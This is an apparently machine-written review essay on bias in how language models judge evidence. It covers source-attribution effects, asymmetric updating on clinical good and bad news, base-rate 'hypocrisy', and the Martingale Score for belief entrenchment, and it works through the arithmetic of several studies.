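| Model | Sources | Keep the brake | Reform the brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Lindner, Cologne institute | 0.650 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Esken, Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung | 0.590 | 0.650 |
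| GPT-4o | Lindner, Cologne institute | 0.770 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4o | Esken, Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung | 0.735 | 0.850 |

Claude Sonnet 4 rated the left-leaning sources lower than the other two whether they argued for reform, as expected, or against it. In the "keep" column, this could be a penalty for taking an unexpected position, and the model wrote that the argument was hard to square with the Social Democrats' usual support for public investment. But the gap was almost twice as large when the sources argued for reform, which looks more like a general preference for the other two sources, or perhaps extra credit for arguing against type. GPT-4o's gaps are small but do change sign, as they would if it penalised unexpected positions. Each row comes from a single conversation per text, so these numbers illustrate how to interpret the comparison but establish very little about either model.

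### The preregistered study

Loi followed the audit with a preregistered study, whose plan was fixed before the data came in. The October 2026 revision of *Epistemic Constitutionalism* describes the study, which produced 2,976 usable ratings of six texts from the United States, Germany and Switzerland, about 19 in each of 154 conditions. The ratings came from five chat systems and one evaluator that used a different rubric, though not all of them rated every topic.

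The clearest example comes from GPT-6 Sol, which rated a national-security argument and an opposing civil-rights argument. Each was attributed in one version to CODEPINK, an American anti-war organisation, and in another to the College Republicans, a conservative student organisation.

| Attributed source | National-security argument | Civil-rights argument |
|---|---|---|
| CODEPINK | 0.359 | 0.742 |
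| College Republicans | 0.639 | 0.721 |
| CODEPINK minus College Republicans | −0.280 | 0.021 |

The interaction is 0.021 − (−0.280), or about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A general dislike of CODEPINK can't explain this on its own, because it would have lowered CODEPINK's rating for the civil-rights argument too.

Still, nearly all of the interaction comes from one cell, CODEPINK on national security. If GPT-6 Sol penalised every unexpected source equally, the College Republicans would have lost about as much on civil rights as CODEPINK did on national security, but they lost almost nothing. Two different explanations fit the four numbers. GPT-6 Sol might rate the two sources equally in general and penalise only CODEPINK for taking an unexpected position. Or it might rate the College Republicans 0.13 higher on any subject and also take 0.15 off whichever source is unexpected. These two effects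 add up to 0.28 on national security and nearly cancel on civil rights, leaving a gap of 0.02.

An unattributed version of each text would help to decide, but the study didn't include one. Without it, the study also can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the College Republicans' name raised it. If GPT-6 Sol would have rated the anonymous national-security argument 0.64, CODEPINK's name lowered the rating by 0.28. If it would have rated the anonymous argument 0.36, CODEPINK's name had no effect, and the College Republicans' name raised the rating by 0.28 because people expect them to make that argument.

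The exploratory audit did include anonymous ratings, and they show that most of the largest gap came from attribution lowering the rating. Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument that governments should treat hostile uses of AI as the main risk at 0.65 when it was anonymous, 0.45 when it was attributed to a politician from the Left party, and 0.35 when it was attributed to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The club's expertise in computer security should, if anything, have raised the rating. Attributing the argument to Germany's federal office for information security did raise it, to 0.78.

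GPT-4o and an evaluator called Jev showed only small interactions in the preregistered study, so it would be wrong to treat GPT-6 Sol's behaviour as typical of language models.

It is also unclear what the low rating measures. In a written evaluation of the national-security argument under CODEPINK's name, the model questioned whether CODEPINK had made it. That doubt is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the reasoning is good. Loi examined the written evaluations for only five pairs, chosen after the data were collected, and the study didn't vary authenticity, credibility and expertise separately. A poor fit between source and position is therefore a plausible explanation for the prominent cases, but the study doesn't isolate it as the cause.

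### What changed between January and October

The January 2026 version of the paper made much stronger claims from the audit alone. It reported that Claude penalised left-leaning sources about three times as heavily as conservative ones for arguing against their expected position. It sorted the German conversations into 14 clean and 7 spoiled, and claimed that the models in the spoiled ones had detected the test and suppressed their bias.

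The revision withdraws all of this. In 24 of the audit's 26 conversations, the model gave its ratings one after another, so it could see its earlier ratings of the same text. A rating of 0.58 for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung might depend on the four or five ratings before it. In both of Claude Sonnet 4's German debt-brake conversations, the sources that fitted the text also came before those that didn't, so the effect of fit can't be separated from the effect of order.

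The claim about suppression had a different problem. In all eight conversations that produced identical ratings under every name, the auditor had worded its requests as a series, but ten other conversations with the same kind of wording produced varying ratings. A model that sees the same paragraph seven times might also repeat its first score because the paragraph hasn't changed. The audit didn't test the January explanation by varying only the wording.

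The January version also got the model's name wrong, reporting results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the logs show Claude Sonnet 4. Earlier checks had missed the errors because they compared the paper with a lab book compiled from the logs, and the lab book contained some of the same mistakes. The remaining claim is narrower and better supported. It is that, for at least some systems and topics, the effect of a source's name depends on what the text attributed to that source argues.

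### A person from China

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) ran a far larger experiment with nationality as the label. They asked four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) for the right position on 24 political and public-health topics, and collected 50 statements per model per topic. All four models then rated each of the 4,800 statements under ten author conditions, including no description, "a person" and "a person from China", for a total of 192,000 ratings.

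With no author named, the models' average agreement was mostly above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered it for all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, the only Chinese model, had the largest fall, at 6.2 percentage points. On international politics the falls were much larger for some models:

| Model | Change in agreement on international politics, "a person from China" against no author |
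|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

Individual answers suggest that DeepSeek Reasoner was reacting to a mismatch between a statement and the views expected of its supposed author, although averages like these suggest a bias against Chinese people. The model agreed 85% with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when "a person" had written it, and 0% when "a person from China" had. It reasoned that a Chinese person would be expected to hold that Taiwan is part of China. When the researchers told the model that it had written a similar statement itself, its agreement fell from 50% to 0%, and it again cited China's official policy.

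Attributing a statement to an American could also lower its score. Grok 2 gave 95% to a statement in favour of universal public healthcare by "a person" and 0% when the author was from the USA, on the grounds that it didn't match the American system. The Chinese label didn't always lower agreement. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements by a person from China (up 1.2 points) and slightly less with those by an American (down 1.5). On environmental topics, there was no visible effect.

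Germani and Spitale think the models assume that people share their government's position, then judge the statement from that position. This explanation fits the examples well. Such a judgment differs from the penalty in Loi's study, because a model answering on behalf of an imagined Chinese citizen isn't holding the text to a stricter standard. The prompt's wording makes this explanation more likely, since the models were asked how far they agreed with a text, not how strong its argument was. The label on the healthcare statement may have made a general principle read as a proposal for the United States.

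The experiment also lacks texts arguing opposite sides of the same topic, which are needed to test for an interaction between source and position. The statements came from models asked for the right position, so probably few defended Beijing's view of Taiwan. If a text defending that view had gained as much from the Chinese label as the pro-independence text lost, the position expected of the source would be the clear explanation. The small reversal on Gaza suggests this explanation, but it comes from a comparison between different topics.

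### Labels that name no side

A label can also affect judgement without suggesting any position. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Each of four groups saw a single label throughout, which attributed the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label. The topics were fairly neutral, and half the comments contained a fallacy, such as treating a tradition as proof that something is right.

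| Label | People's average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

The human labels made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad, shrinking the gap between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. The labels didn't make people more generous in general, since ratings of the sound comments averaged 3.84 and hardly changed with the label. People who saw a human label also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

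GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same labels. Labels had a small overall effect on their ratings, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. The penalty for fallacies didn't depend on the label. On this task, the labels swayed people much more than they swayed the models.

That doesn't make the models better judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash separated sound comments from fallacious ones by 1.24 points, GPT-5.2 by 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.66. The people who saw no label separated them by more than any of the three models did, if people and models use a five-point scale in comparable ways.

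These results don't conflict with Loi's or with those of Germani and Spitale. "Written by a human" doesn't suggest which side the author would take, so a model has no expected position to compare with the comment. A model that ignores the labels "human" and "AI" could still rate a comment lower when it is attributed to CODEPINK. Nahar and colleagues also chose tasks in which the label carried no useful information, and they suggest testing labels that do.

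### Two norms for using the source

An interaction shows that a model uses the source, but not whether it should. Loi contrasts two answers, labelled Platonic and Liberal (in a constitutional sense, not a party-political one). On the Platonic view, a model should judge an argument by its logic and evidence alone. On the Liberal view, the source may count, provided that the model states its reasons openly and applies the same kind of reasoning whichever side the source is on. Loi's test for such norms, taken from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is that a norm is acceptable if nobody who wants shared inquiry to work could reasonably reject it.

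Everyone agrees that the Platonic rule suits mathematical proofs, which a reader can check line by line. Loi prefers the Liberal view because most of what models read contains claims they have to take on someone's word, so it matters who makes them. Loi adds that nobody can write down in advance how much each source should count in each situation, so a model needs to be able to reason about sources and explain itself when challenged.

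The hardest case for both views is a speaker who argues against their own interest, such as a tobacco executive who admits that smoking is dangerous. People usually find such admissions more convincing than the same words from a campaigner, and Bayes' rule can justify giving them more weight.

Go back to the wage subsidy, and suppose a model is 70% sure that it works. The taxpayers' group announces that it doesn't. Like the earlier user who detests wage subsidies, the group would probably say this in any case. The employers' federation would hardly ever say so if the subsidy worked, because its members would lose money. With some invented figures:

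| Who says the subsidy fails | Chance of saying so if it works | Chance of saying so if it fails | Likelihood ratio for failure | Probability that it works, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers' group | 80% | 95% | 1.2 | 66% |
| Employers' federation | 2% | 20% | 10 | 19% |
| Federation, if 5% of such statements are forged | 6.9% | 24% | 3.5 | 40% |

The first two rows are a problem for the Platonic view if it is meant as a rule for what to believe. A model that ignores the source has to react equally to both announcements, so it discards most of the information in the federation's announcement.

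The last row shows what is reasonable in the CODEPINK evaluation. Suppose 5% of statements under the federation's name are forgeries, and a forger would always write that the subsidy fails. Since the real federation rarely says this, the chance that such a statement is forged rises from 5% to 42%. A surprising statement should therefore make the model doubt the attribution, which should weaken the statement's effect. But the statement is still stronger evidence than a genuine one from the taxpayers' group. On these figures, nearly half of all statements under the federation's name would have to be forged before the surprising statement became the weaker evidence.

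Loi sets similar conditions. The source must really have made the statement and must really stand to lose something by making it, the potential loss must be relevant to whether the source is reliable, and the model must know enough about the context to judge that loss. These conditions exclude many statements. A newspaper that wants an employer to criticise the subsidy can probably find one among thousands, so one company's complaint is much weaker evidence than an official statement by the federation. Willingness to risk a loss is also better evidence of honesty than of knowledge. A person living in China who publicly supported Taiwanese independence might take a serious risk, which is good evidence that they mean it, but not that they are right about sovereignty.

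Loi also warns that the expected position must come from a source's actual record, not a stereotype. "A person from China" has no such record, but DeepSeek Reasoner assigned that person a government's opinion and gave the statement a zero on that basis.

### Strength, credibility and authenticity

Much of the disagreement between the two norms disappears once the model has to answer three questions separately:

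- How well do the stated reasons support the conclusion?
- How far should one trust this source on this subject?
- Did the source really write this?

The Platonic rule seems right for the first question. If the federation and the taxpayers' group submit the same paragraph, its logic is equally sound or unsound, so scoring it differently is a mistake. The source matters for the other two questions, and all three answers can affect how far the model changes its position on the subsidy. Some arguments mix these questions. If the paragraph says that firms would have hired the same people without the subsidy, the employers are better placed to know this than the taxpayers' group. The model can treat that premise as more credible when it comes from the federation, as long as its answer gives this as the reason for the higher rating. Loi's revision recommends dividing mixed arguments in a similar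 way.

This also answers part of Loi's case against fixed rules. Loi argues that a Platonic designer would have to list in advance how bad every possible deviation is, or pretend that all deviations are equally bad. But a designer doesn't need such a list, because Bayes' rule stays the same while the likelihoods change with the context. Loi proposes something similar, that context should determine the inputs to the reasoning but not its structure.

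A practical weakness of the Liberal view is that unequal treatment is hard to prove. If a model gives conservatives more credit than progressives for arguing against type, it may be biased, or the difference may reflect an assumption that conservatives lose more by doing so. Loi accepts that two systems could follow the same norms and reach different judgements, and that a gap between sources doesn't by itself show a violation. This could be used to excuse a biased model. To make that harder, a tester could invent two organisations with opposite politics, equally long records and the same documented loss (each lost a third of its funding after publishing the statement, say), and check that the model gives them equal credit.

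The same approach would settle what GPT-6 Sol's 0.359 means. A tester could repeat the four combinations in separate conversations, add an anonymous version of each text, and ask the three questions separately. In half the runs, the prompt would say that CODEPINK's spokesperson had confirmed the statement. If the argument's strength is no longer rated low in those runs, the model was rating the argument lower because it doubted that the statement came from CODEPINK. If the rating stays low, the model is holding the argument to a stricter standard because CODEPINK made it.

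## Reacting differently to bad news and to socially unwelcome conclusions

A model could also treat evidence differently because of the conclusion's content, regardless of who believes it or wants it to be true. It might react more strongly to bad news than to good news, or judge a conclusion more harshly if it sounds prejudiced, even when the statistics support it.

### Patients who get worse and patients who get better

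The most detailed test of how models react to bad news is *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026). It uses the intensive care records of 1,000 patients who went on a mechanical ventilator and 1,000 similar patients who didn't. At up to four points in each patient's first day, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours.

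The matched versions of each case kept the patient's earlier measurements and the model's earlier estimate, and differed only in the new measurements. In the worsening versions, the patient breathed faster, had less oxygen in the blood and needed more supplemental oxygen. In the improving versions, each measurement changed by the same amount in the other direction.

| Strength | Breaths per minute | Blood oxygen saturation | Supplemental oxygen |
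|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 litre per minute |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 litres per minute |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 litres per minute |

Two control versions contained no news, only a repeat of the old measurements or a statement that there were no new ones. Zeng and Zhang ran this part of the study only on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without extended thinking. The model answered eight versions of each of 4,545 starting points, giving 36,360 answers.

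The model's estimate barely changed after the controls and usually moved in the right direction after real news. Strong worsening raised it by 45 percentage points on average, while strong improvement lowered it by only 26.

### Correcting for the room left on the scale

A patient who starts at 20% has 80 points of room to go up and only 20 to go down, so unequal movements in percentage points prove little. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each rise by the room above the starting estimate, and each fall by the room below it:

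normalised asymmetry = rise / (100 − starting estimate) − fall / starting estimate

If bad news would move a patient from 40% up to 70% and good news would move the same patient from 40% down to 20%, each change covers half the available range, so the score is zero. A positive score means a stronger response to bad news.

| Strength | Average rise after worsening | Average fall after improvement | Normalised asymmetry |
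|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | −0.030 |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | 0.061 |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | 0.158 |

The correction slightly reversed the asymmetry for subtle evidence but did not remove it for moderate or strong evidence. With strong evidence, worsening produced the larger proportional change in 67% of cases and improvement in 27%. The two were equal in the rest.

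This correction isn't neutral, though. A fair reader moves equally far in log-odds, and that gives a score of zero only when the starting estimate is 50%. Here is what the formula gives for a fair reader whose evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 in either direction:

| Starting estimate | After worsening / improvement | Share of room used, up / down | Normalised asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% / 6% | 0.38 / 0.71 | −0.33 |
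| 50% | 80% / 20% | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0 |
| 80% | 94% / 50% | 0.71 / 0.38 | 0.33 |

So the scores are hard to interpret without knowing where the patients started. Zeng and Zhang don't report movements in log-odds, but we can get a rough idea of them from a single imaginary patient who starts at 40% and moves by the averages above. That patient's normalised scores would be −0.02, 0.05 and 0.11, which are fairly close to the real ones. In log-odds, the patient would move up 0.66 and down 0.52 on subtle evidence, and up 2.16 and down 1.37 on strong evidence. On this reckoning, the model responds more to worsening at every strength, and the formula hides this for subtle evidence. (A fair reader starting at 40% would score about −0.08 on evidence that weak, not −0.03.)

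Scores for the real patients varied a lot, however. When Zeng and Zhang split the patients into four groups by starting estimate, the score for strong evidence was 0.324 in the lowest group and between 0.036 and 0.067 in the others. A fair reader would score below zero for patients who start low, so 0.324 is a large departure from fairness if the evidence was equally strong in both directions. The top group's 0.067 is much weaker evidence of unfairness, because if those patients started well above 50%, a fair reader would score higher than that, and the model may have responded more to their improvement.

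### Whether the evidence was equally strong

The two versions also match worst for the low-risk patients. For example, a patient might breathe 18 times a minute, have an oxygen saturation of 96% and get two litres of oxygen a minute. Strong worsening changes these to 32 breaths, 89% and six litres, which would alarm a doctor. Strong improvement by the same amounts would mean 4 breaths a minute, which is dangerous, and a saturation of 103%, which is impossible.

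Zeng and Zhang kept the altered values within physiological limits, so this patient's improvement had to be smaller than the worsening. A fair reader would respond less to the improvement for that reason. The mismatch grows with the size of the change, so it could also partly explain why the asymmetry grew with the strength of the evidence.

Even where there is room in both directions, equal changes in breathing rate needn't have equal likelihood ratios. For patients in a similar starting condition, a researcher could use the hospital records to count how often each change occurred in those who were later ventilated and in those who weren't. The researcher could then compare the resulting likelihood ratios with how far the model's predictions moved. Without that comparison, the study shows that Qwen3-8B reacts more to this kind of worsening than to this kind of improvement, but not how much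 of the difference is bias.

The model was also a poor forecaster. When it judged each point in time separately, its AUC was 0.545, where 0.5 is guessing. Its average squared error was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. A model that can predict ventilation might handle good and bad news quite differently.

If the asymmetry is real, it matters most when a model follows the same patient over time. Suppose the imaginary patient at 40% has a strong setback and then recovers completely, and the model's estimate rises by 2.16 in log-odds and then falls by 1.37. The estimate would end at 59%, although the patient is back in the original condition.

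Something like this may have happened with the unaltered records. Qwen3-8B's estimates averaged 9.5 points higher when it could see its previous assessment than when it couldn't. Seeing that assessment increased its error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%. All eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested this way became less accurate on average.

They also replaced the previous estimate with an invented one and left the current measurements unchanged. Raising the invented estimate from 10% to 90% raised Qwen3-8B's new estimate by 26 points. Warning the model that its earlier assessment might be wrong slightly reduced this effect but made its forecasts a little worse. A stricter rule used the history only when the measurements had clearly changed in the same direction as the revision. This rule avoided most of the added error but discarded the history in 94% of cases.

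### A cautious decision and a biased estimate

Missing a deterioration can kill a patient, while a needless check wastes a few minutes. That is a good reason to act on even a low probability of deterioration, but it doesn't justify a model reacting more to bad news by reporting a higher probability. The same distinction applies to MacCoun's threshold for declaring a drug safe.

Suppose a hospital considers a missed deterioration 19 times as bad as a needless check. It should then check every patient whose risk is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. A patient at 30% now improves, and the new measurements have a likelihood ratio of 10 against needing a ventilator. The patient's estimated risk should fall to 4%, low enough to leave the watch list. If a model gives good news only about two-thirds of its proper weight in log-odds, its estimate falls only to 9%, and the checks continue. The 5% threshold already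 accounts for the greater harm of a miss, so the model's estimate includes a second, undisclosed adjustment for the same harm.

The same estimate also informs several decisions. One doctor may use it to decide whether to prepare a ventilator, and another to decide whether the patient can give up an intensive care bed to someone sicker. Errors in these decisions cause different harms, so no single exaggeration suits both. When missing a case would be especially harmful, a model can report an estimate of 4% and still recommend hourly checks.

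A subtler defence is that nobody knows exactly how good the measurements are. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025), a study of stock-market forecasting, summarises Epstein and Schneider's (2008) theory that when the quality of news is unknown, investors who dislike such uncertainty treat bad news as highly informative and discount good news.

In the hospital, a reading's likelihood ratio might be somewhere between 1.5 and 6. A doctor who always prepares for the worst would use 6 for a bad reading and 1.5 for a good one. A bad reading would then raise the doctor's estimate from 40% to 80%, while a good one would lower it only to 31%. This approach is pessimistic but defensible as a guide to action, though it makes little sense as a way to estimate probability, because it assumes that the same instrument is excellent when it gives bad readings and poor when it gives good ones.

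A source of evidence is sometimes more reliable in one direction than the other. Companies have an incentive to report good earnings, so *Huge If True* (2026) presents a model of investors in which good and bad surprises can differ in how informative they are. In intensive care, such a difference could favour the opposite asymmetry to the one Zeng and Zhang found. A loose finger probe tends to give falsely low oxygen readings, which is a reason to react less to a sudden drop.

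Outcomes can distinguish these explanations. If the model gives a group of improving patients a 9% chance of needing a ventilator and 9% of them go on to need one, its small response to the good news was right. If only 4% do, its estimates were too high, even if it had good reasons for caution.

### Learning more from wins than from losses

An older experiment found an asymmetry in favour of good news. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3 play slot machines. The model made 96 visits in total to four imaginary casinos, each time choosing between two machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. The prompt listed its earlier results, so the model could pick up patterns from that text without any change to its weights, which is what "in-context learning" means.

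To describe how the model learned, Schubert and colleagues fitted a standard formula from psychology to its choices:

new value = old value + learning rate × (payout − old value)

The two fitted learning rates were 0.87 for payouts above a machine's old value and 0.10 for payouts below it. If the model valued a machine at 25 cents, a win would raise that to 47 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 22.5.

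In a variant that also showed what the other machine would have paid, the asymmetry reversed for that machine, and the model learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins. Both patterns favour the choice the model has already made. When the prompt attributed the plays to someone else, the model learned equally from wins and losses. This fits the later finding by Kumaran and colleagues that displaying an answer strengthens a model's confidence only if the model takes the answer to be its own.

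Schubert and colleagues point out that this can be rational in these games. They trained small networks only to win as much as possible, and the networks learned the same asymmetries. The formula suggests a possible reason. With the two fitted learning rates, the estimated value of a machine that pays out 75% of the time would settle around 48 cents, and the estimate for a machine that pays out 25% of the time would settle around 37 cents. The true averages are 37.5 and 12.5 cents. Both estimates are far too high, but the better machine still has the higher one, which is all a gambler needs to choose between them.

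So a rule can lead to good decisions and still give bad estimates, as caution does in the hospital. Schubert and colleagues left open whether the models would drop the asymmetry in tasks where it does harm. Claude v1.3 is now very old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but it does show that not all models react more to bad news.

### Condemning a person for using base rates

Many people would call it sexist to say that a man is more likely than a woman to be a doctor when both work at the same hospital and both have performed surgery. In 2019, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji found that people condemned a speaker who said this, although their own probability estimates also depended on sex.

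Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated the research with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, which reports five experiments with 48 conditions and more than 5,000 trials. Both models are now old.

In the main experiment, each model first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. It estimated how likely the man was to be the pilot, was told that either the man or the woman, depending on the conversation, had spoken to air traffic control, and then estimated again. After some unrelated questions, it read about the two people who had performed surgery and said who was more likely to be a doctor. It then read "Person X's" statement that the man was more likely to be a doctor, and rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the statement was from 1 to 7.

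The other experiments included the doctor question without the pilot problem, and versions about a man and a woman who had both carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete. The table shows the average of the four ratings, where 4 is neutral, and the share of answers that agreed with Person X in brackets.

| Person X says the man is more likely to be a... | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
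|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2.3 (7%) | 1.8 (0%) | 1.0 (0%) |
| Doctor, asked after the pilot problem | 3.3 (20%) | 2.2 (0%) | 1.0 (0%) |
| Butcher | 3.5 (36%) | 2.9 (4%) | 1.1 (0%) |
| Firefighter | 3.5 (40%) | 2.5 (0%) | 2.4 (61%) |
| Construction worker | 3.8 (41%) | 3.6 (44%) | 1.5 (1%) |

Both models were harsher than people in every row. In another experiment, each model had an imaginary 30 cents to share with Person X. Claude gave 15 cents when Person X said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors, and nothing when Person X said the man was more likely to be one. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents in both cases. People, who had real money, gave an average of 10 cents in the first case and 4 cents in the second.

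Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models used base rates (how common men and women are in each job) in their own estimates. But in the doctor problem, both models always answered that the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors, rather than drawing Person X's conclusion. That answer was correct by their own figures, because in a separate experiment they nearly always estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery is a doctor, whatever their sex.

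The base rate matters only if some nurses perform surgery. Say 60% of doctors and 15% of nurses do, so having performed surgery has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of being the doctor. If the prior probability of being the doctor is 70% for a man and 30% for a woman, it rises to 90% for the man and 63% for the woman. Someone who accepts these numbers should agree with Person X, but someone who thinks nurses never operate should call the statement inaccurate.

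The pilot problem gives some support to the charge of hypocrisy. Both models almost always answered that flight attendants never speak to air traffic control, which means that anyone who did so must be the pilot. Yet Claude's final estimates that the person was the pilot averaged 99.5% for the man and 95.5% for the woman, and GPT-4o's averaged 98% and 92%. Sex affected the models' estimates when, by their own figures, it should have made no difference, though the effect was much smaller than in people (90% and 68%).

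The firefighter version is better evidence. Many people who aren't firefighters have put out a fire, so the base rate should matter, and Claude agreed with Person X in 129 of 210 conversations. But its ratings were so low and so close together that it must have rated the statement below the neutral point in more than half of those 129, which is inconsistent with having just endorsed it.

### Judging accuracy and judging fairness

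A model could reasonably rate a statement as accurate but unfair. Base rates may support a guess about someone's job, even though it may be wrong to say the guess aloud or treat the person accordingly. So a model that has just agreed with a statement contradicts itself if it then rates the statement as inaccurate, but not if it rates it as unfair.

The models hardly distinguished accuracy from fairness. In the main experiment, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on all four scales. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness every time and for accuracy in 99.6% of conversations. Claude may have thought Person X had the facts wrong, or its disapproval may have spread from one scale to the others. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the models gave all their ratings together, in response to a question about a statement that many people find offensive.

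The usual direction of such errors may also vary between models. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examines social-desirability bias, a preference for answers that sound acceptable, in models that label texts for social scientists. Some errors make online content look less harmful than it is, and others make political opinion look more moderate. Because models err in different directions, switching models halfway through a project could reverse a researcher's finding even if the analysis stays the same.

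To test whether a socially unwelcome conclusion gets harsher scrutiny, a tester needs a version of the problem with the same arithmetic but no offensive conclusion. The tester could replace the man and woman with employees from a hospital's north and south buildings, where 70% of the doctors work in the north building, and 60% of doctors and 15% of nurses perform surgery. Person X would say that the employee from the north building is more likely to be a doctor. Stating all the figures in both versions would stop the model from assuming that nurses never operate.

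The tester would ask about accuracy and fairness in separate conversations. A fair model should give both versions the same accuracy rating, because the calculation is the same. It may rate the version about sex as less fair, but that alone wouldn't be a double standard about evidence. The tester could also include an accurate claim that is unflattering to men, such as that a man is more likely than a woman to have a conviction for violence. If, on the same figures, the model rates that claim accurate and the claim about doctors inaccurate, its standard for accuracy depends on which group the conclusion offends.

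## Detecting bias from the predictability of belief changes

Matched pairs work when the evidence is a text that someone can rewrite to support the opposite conclusion. If a model forecasts an election over three months, there is only one real sequence of news. If it decides whether a conference should accept a real paper, reversing the evidence would mean rewriting the reviews and the authors' replies. If its belief changes partway through its own reasoning, there is no outside text to reverse.

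In these cases a tester can look at how the model's confidence changes across hundreds of unrelated questions. It will rise on some and fall on others, but if the model weighs evidence fairly, knowing its starting confidence shouldn't help predict the average change.

### Why fair updates average out

Take the reader of the wage-subsidy study who starts out 90% sure of H, the claim that the subsidy raises employment. Before seeing the result, this reader expects it to support H in 7,520 of 10,000 cases, which would take the belief to 97.5%, and to go against H in the other 2,480, which would take it to 67.1%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the average is where the reader began:

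0.752 × 97.5% + 0.248 × 67.1% = 90%

The same thing happens with any study. Write E for a result that supports H. The belief after E is P(H and E) / P(E), so multiplying it by P(E), the chance of seeing that result, leaves P(H and E). Doing the same for the other result and adding the two gives

P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)

This is the law of total expectation for two outcomes, under which the overall average equals the weighted average of each case's average. Mathematicians call a sequence of beliefs with this property a martingale. Intuitively, a reader who expects the study to leave them more confident, on average, should already be more confident.

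The property concerns the average change, not the most likely one. This reader's belief will rise three times out of four, but by only 7.5 points. The rest of the time it will fall by 23 points, so the rises and falls cancel on average.

The proof averages over the results the reader expects, but a tester can only average over the results that actually occur. Suppose that studies like this one support H nine times out of ten, and the reader doesn't know it. The reader's belief will then rise to 94.5% on average, even though every update follows Bayes' rule. So a predictable drift means either that the reader handles evidence badly or that the reader's expectations were wrong.

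### The Martingale Score

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property to test how models learn from examples in a prompt. They checked whether a model's predictions stay the same, on average, when the model fills in missing examples itself. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the property to reasoning. They fitted a straight line to a model's belief changes:

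belief change = M × prior belief + constant + error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a fair model. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. At a score of 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% rises 6 points more, on average, than one that starts at 20%.

To see what the score detects, suppose the readers of the wage-subsidy study start at 90% on half of their questions and at 10% on the other half, and their expectations about the results are correct.

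| Reader | From 90%, after a result for H / against H | Average belief afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 97.5% / 67% | 90% | 0 |
| Ignores all evidence | 90% / 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Counts the prior twice | 98% / 81% | 94% | 0.10 |
| Gives all evidence half its weight | 95% / 81% | 91.5% | 0.04 |
| Overreacts twofold | 99.4% / 32% | 83% | −0.18 |

The score detects readers who count the prior twice, which is asymmetric scrutiny. But a reader who gives all evidence half its proper weight also gets a positive score, despite treating both sides alike, and a reader who ignores all evidence gets a perfect score. The score therefore can't replace the three conditions for even-handed updating.

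### Forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He et al. tested three kinds of question. The first were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, where people predict future events. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For the third, the model saw real abstracts and reviews and acted as an area chair, the person who decides whether a conference accepts a paper.

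The six models, all old now, were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Each did so with no special prompt, with a prompt to be critical of its own opinion, and with a one-sided prompt to mention only arguments for what it already believed. The table averages the published scores over the six models, and the last column also averages over the three prompts.

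| Questions | Step by step, no prompt | Step by step, critical prompt | Step by step, one-sided prompt | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 | 0.143 |

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. Each score measures the drift over a single step of reasoning, so although the scores look small, the drift could add up to much more over a long chain of steps. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models that its developer had trained to reason at length, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the others.

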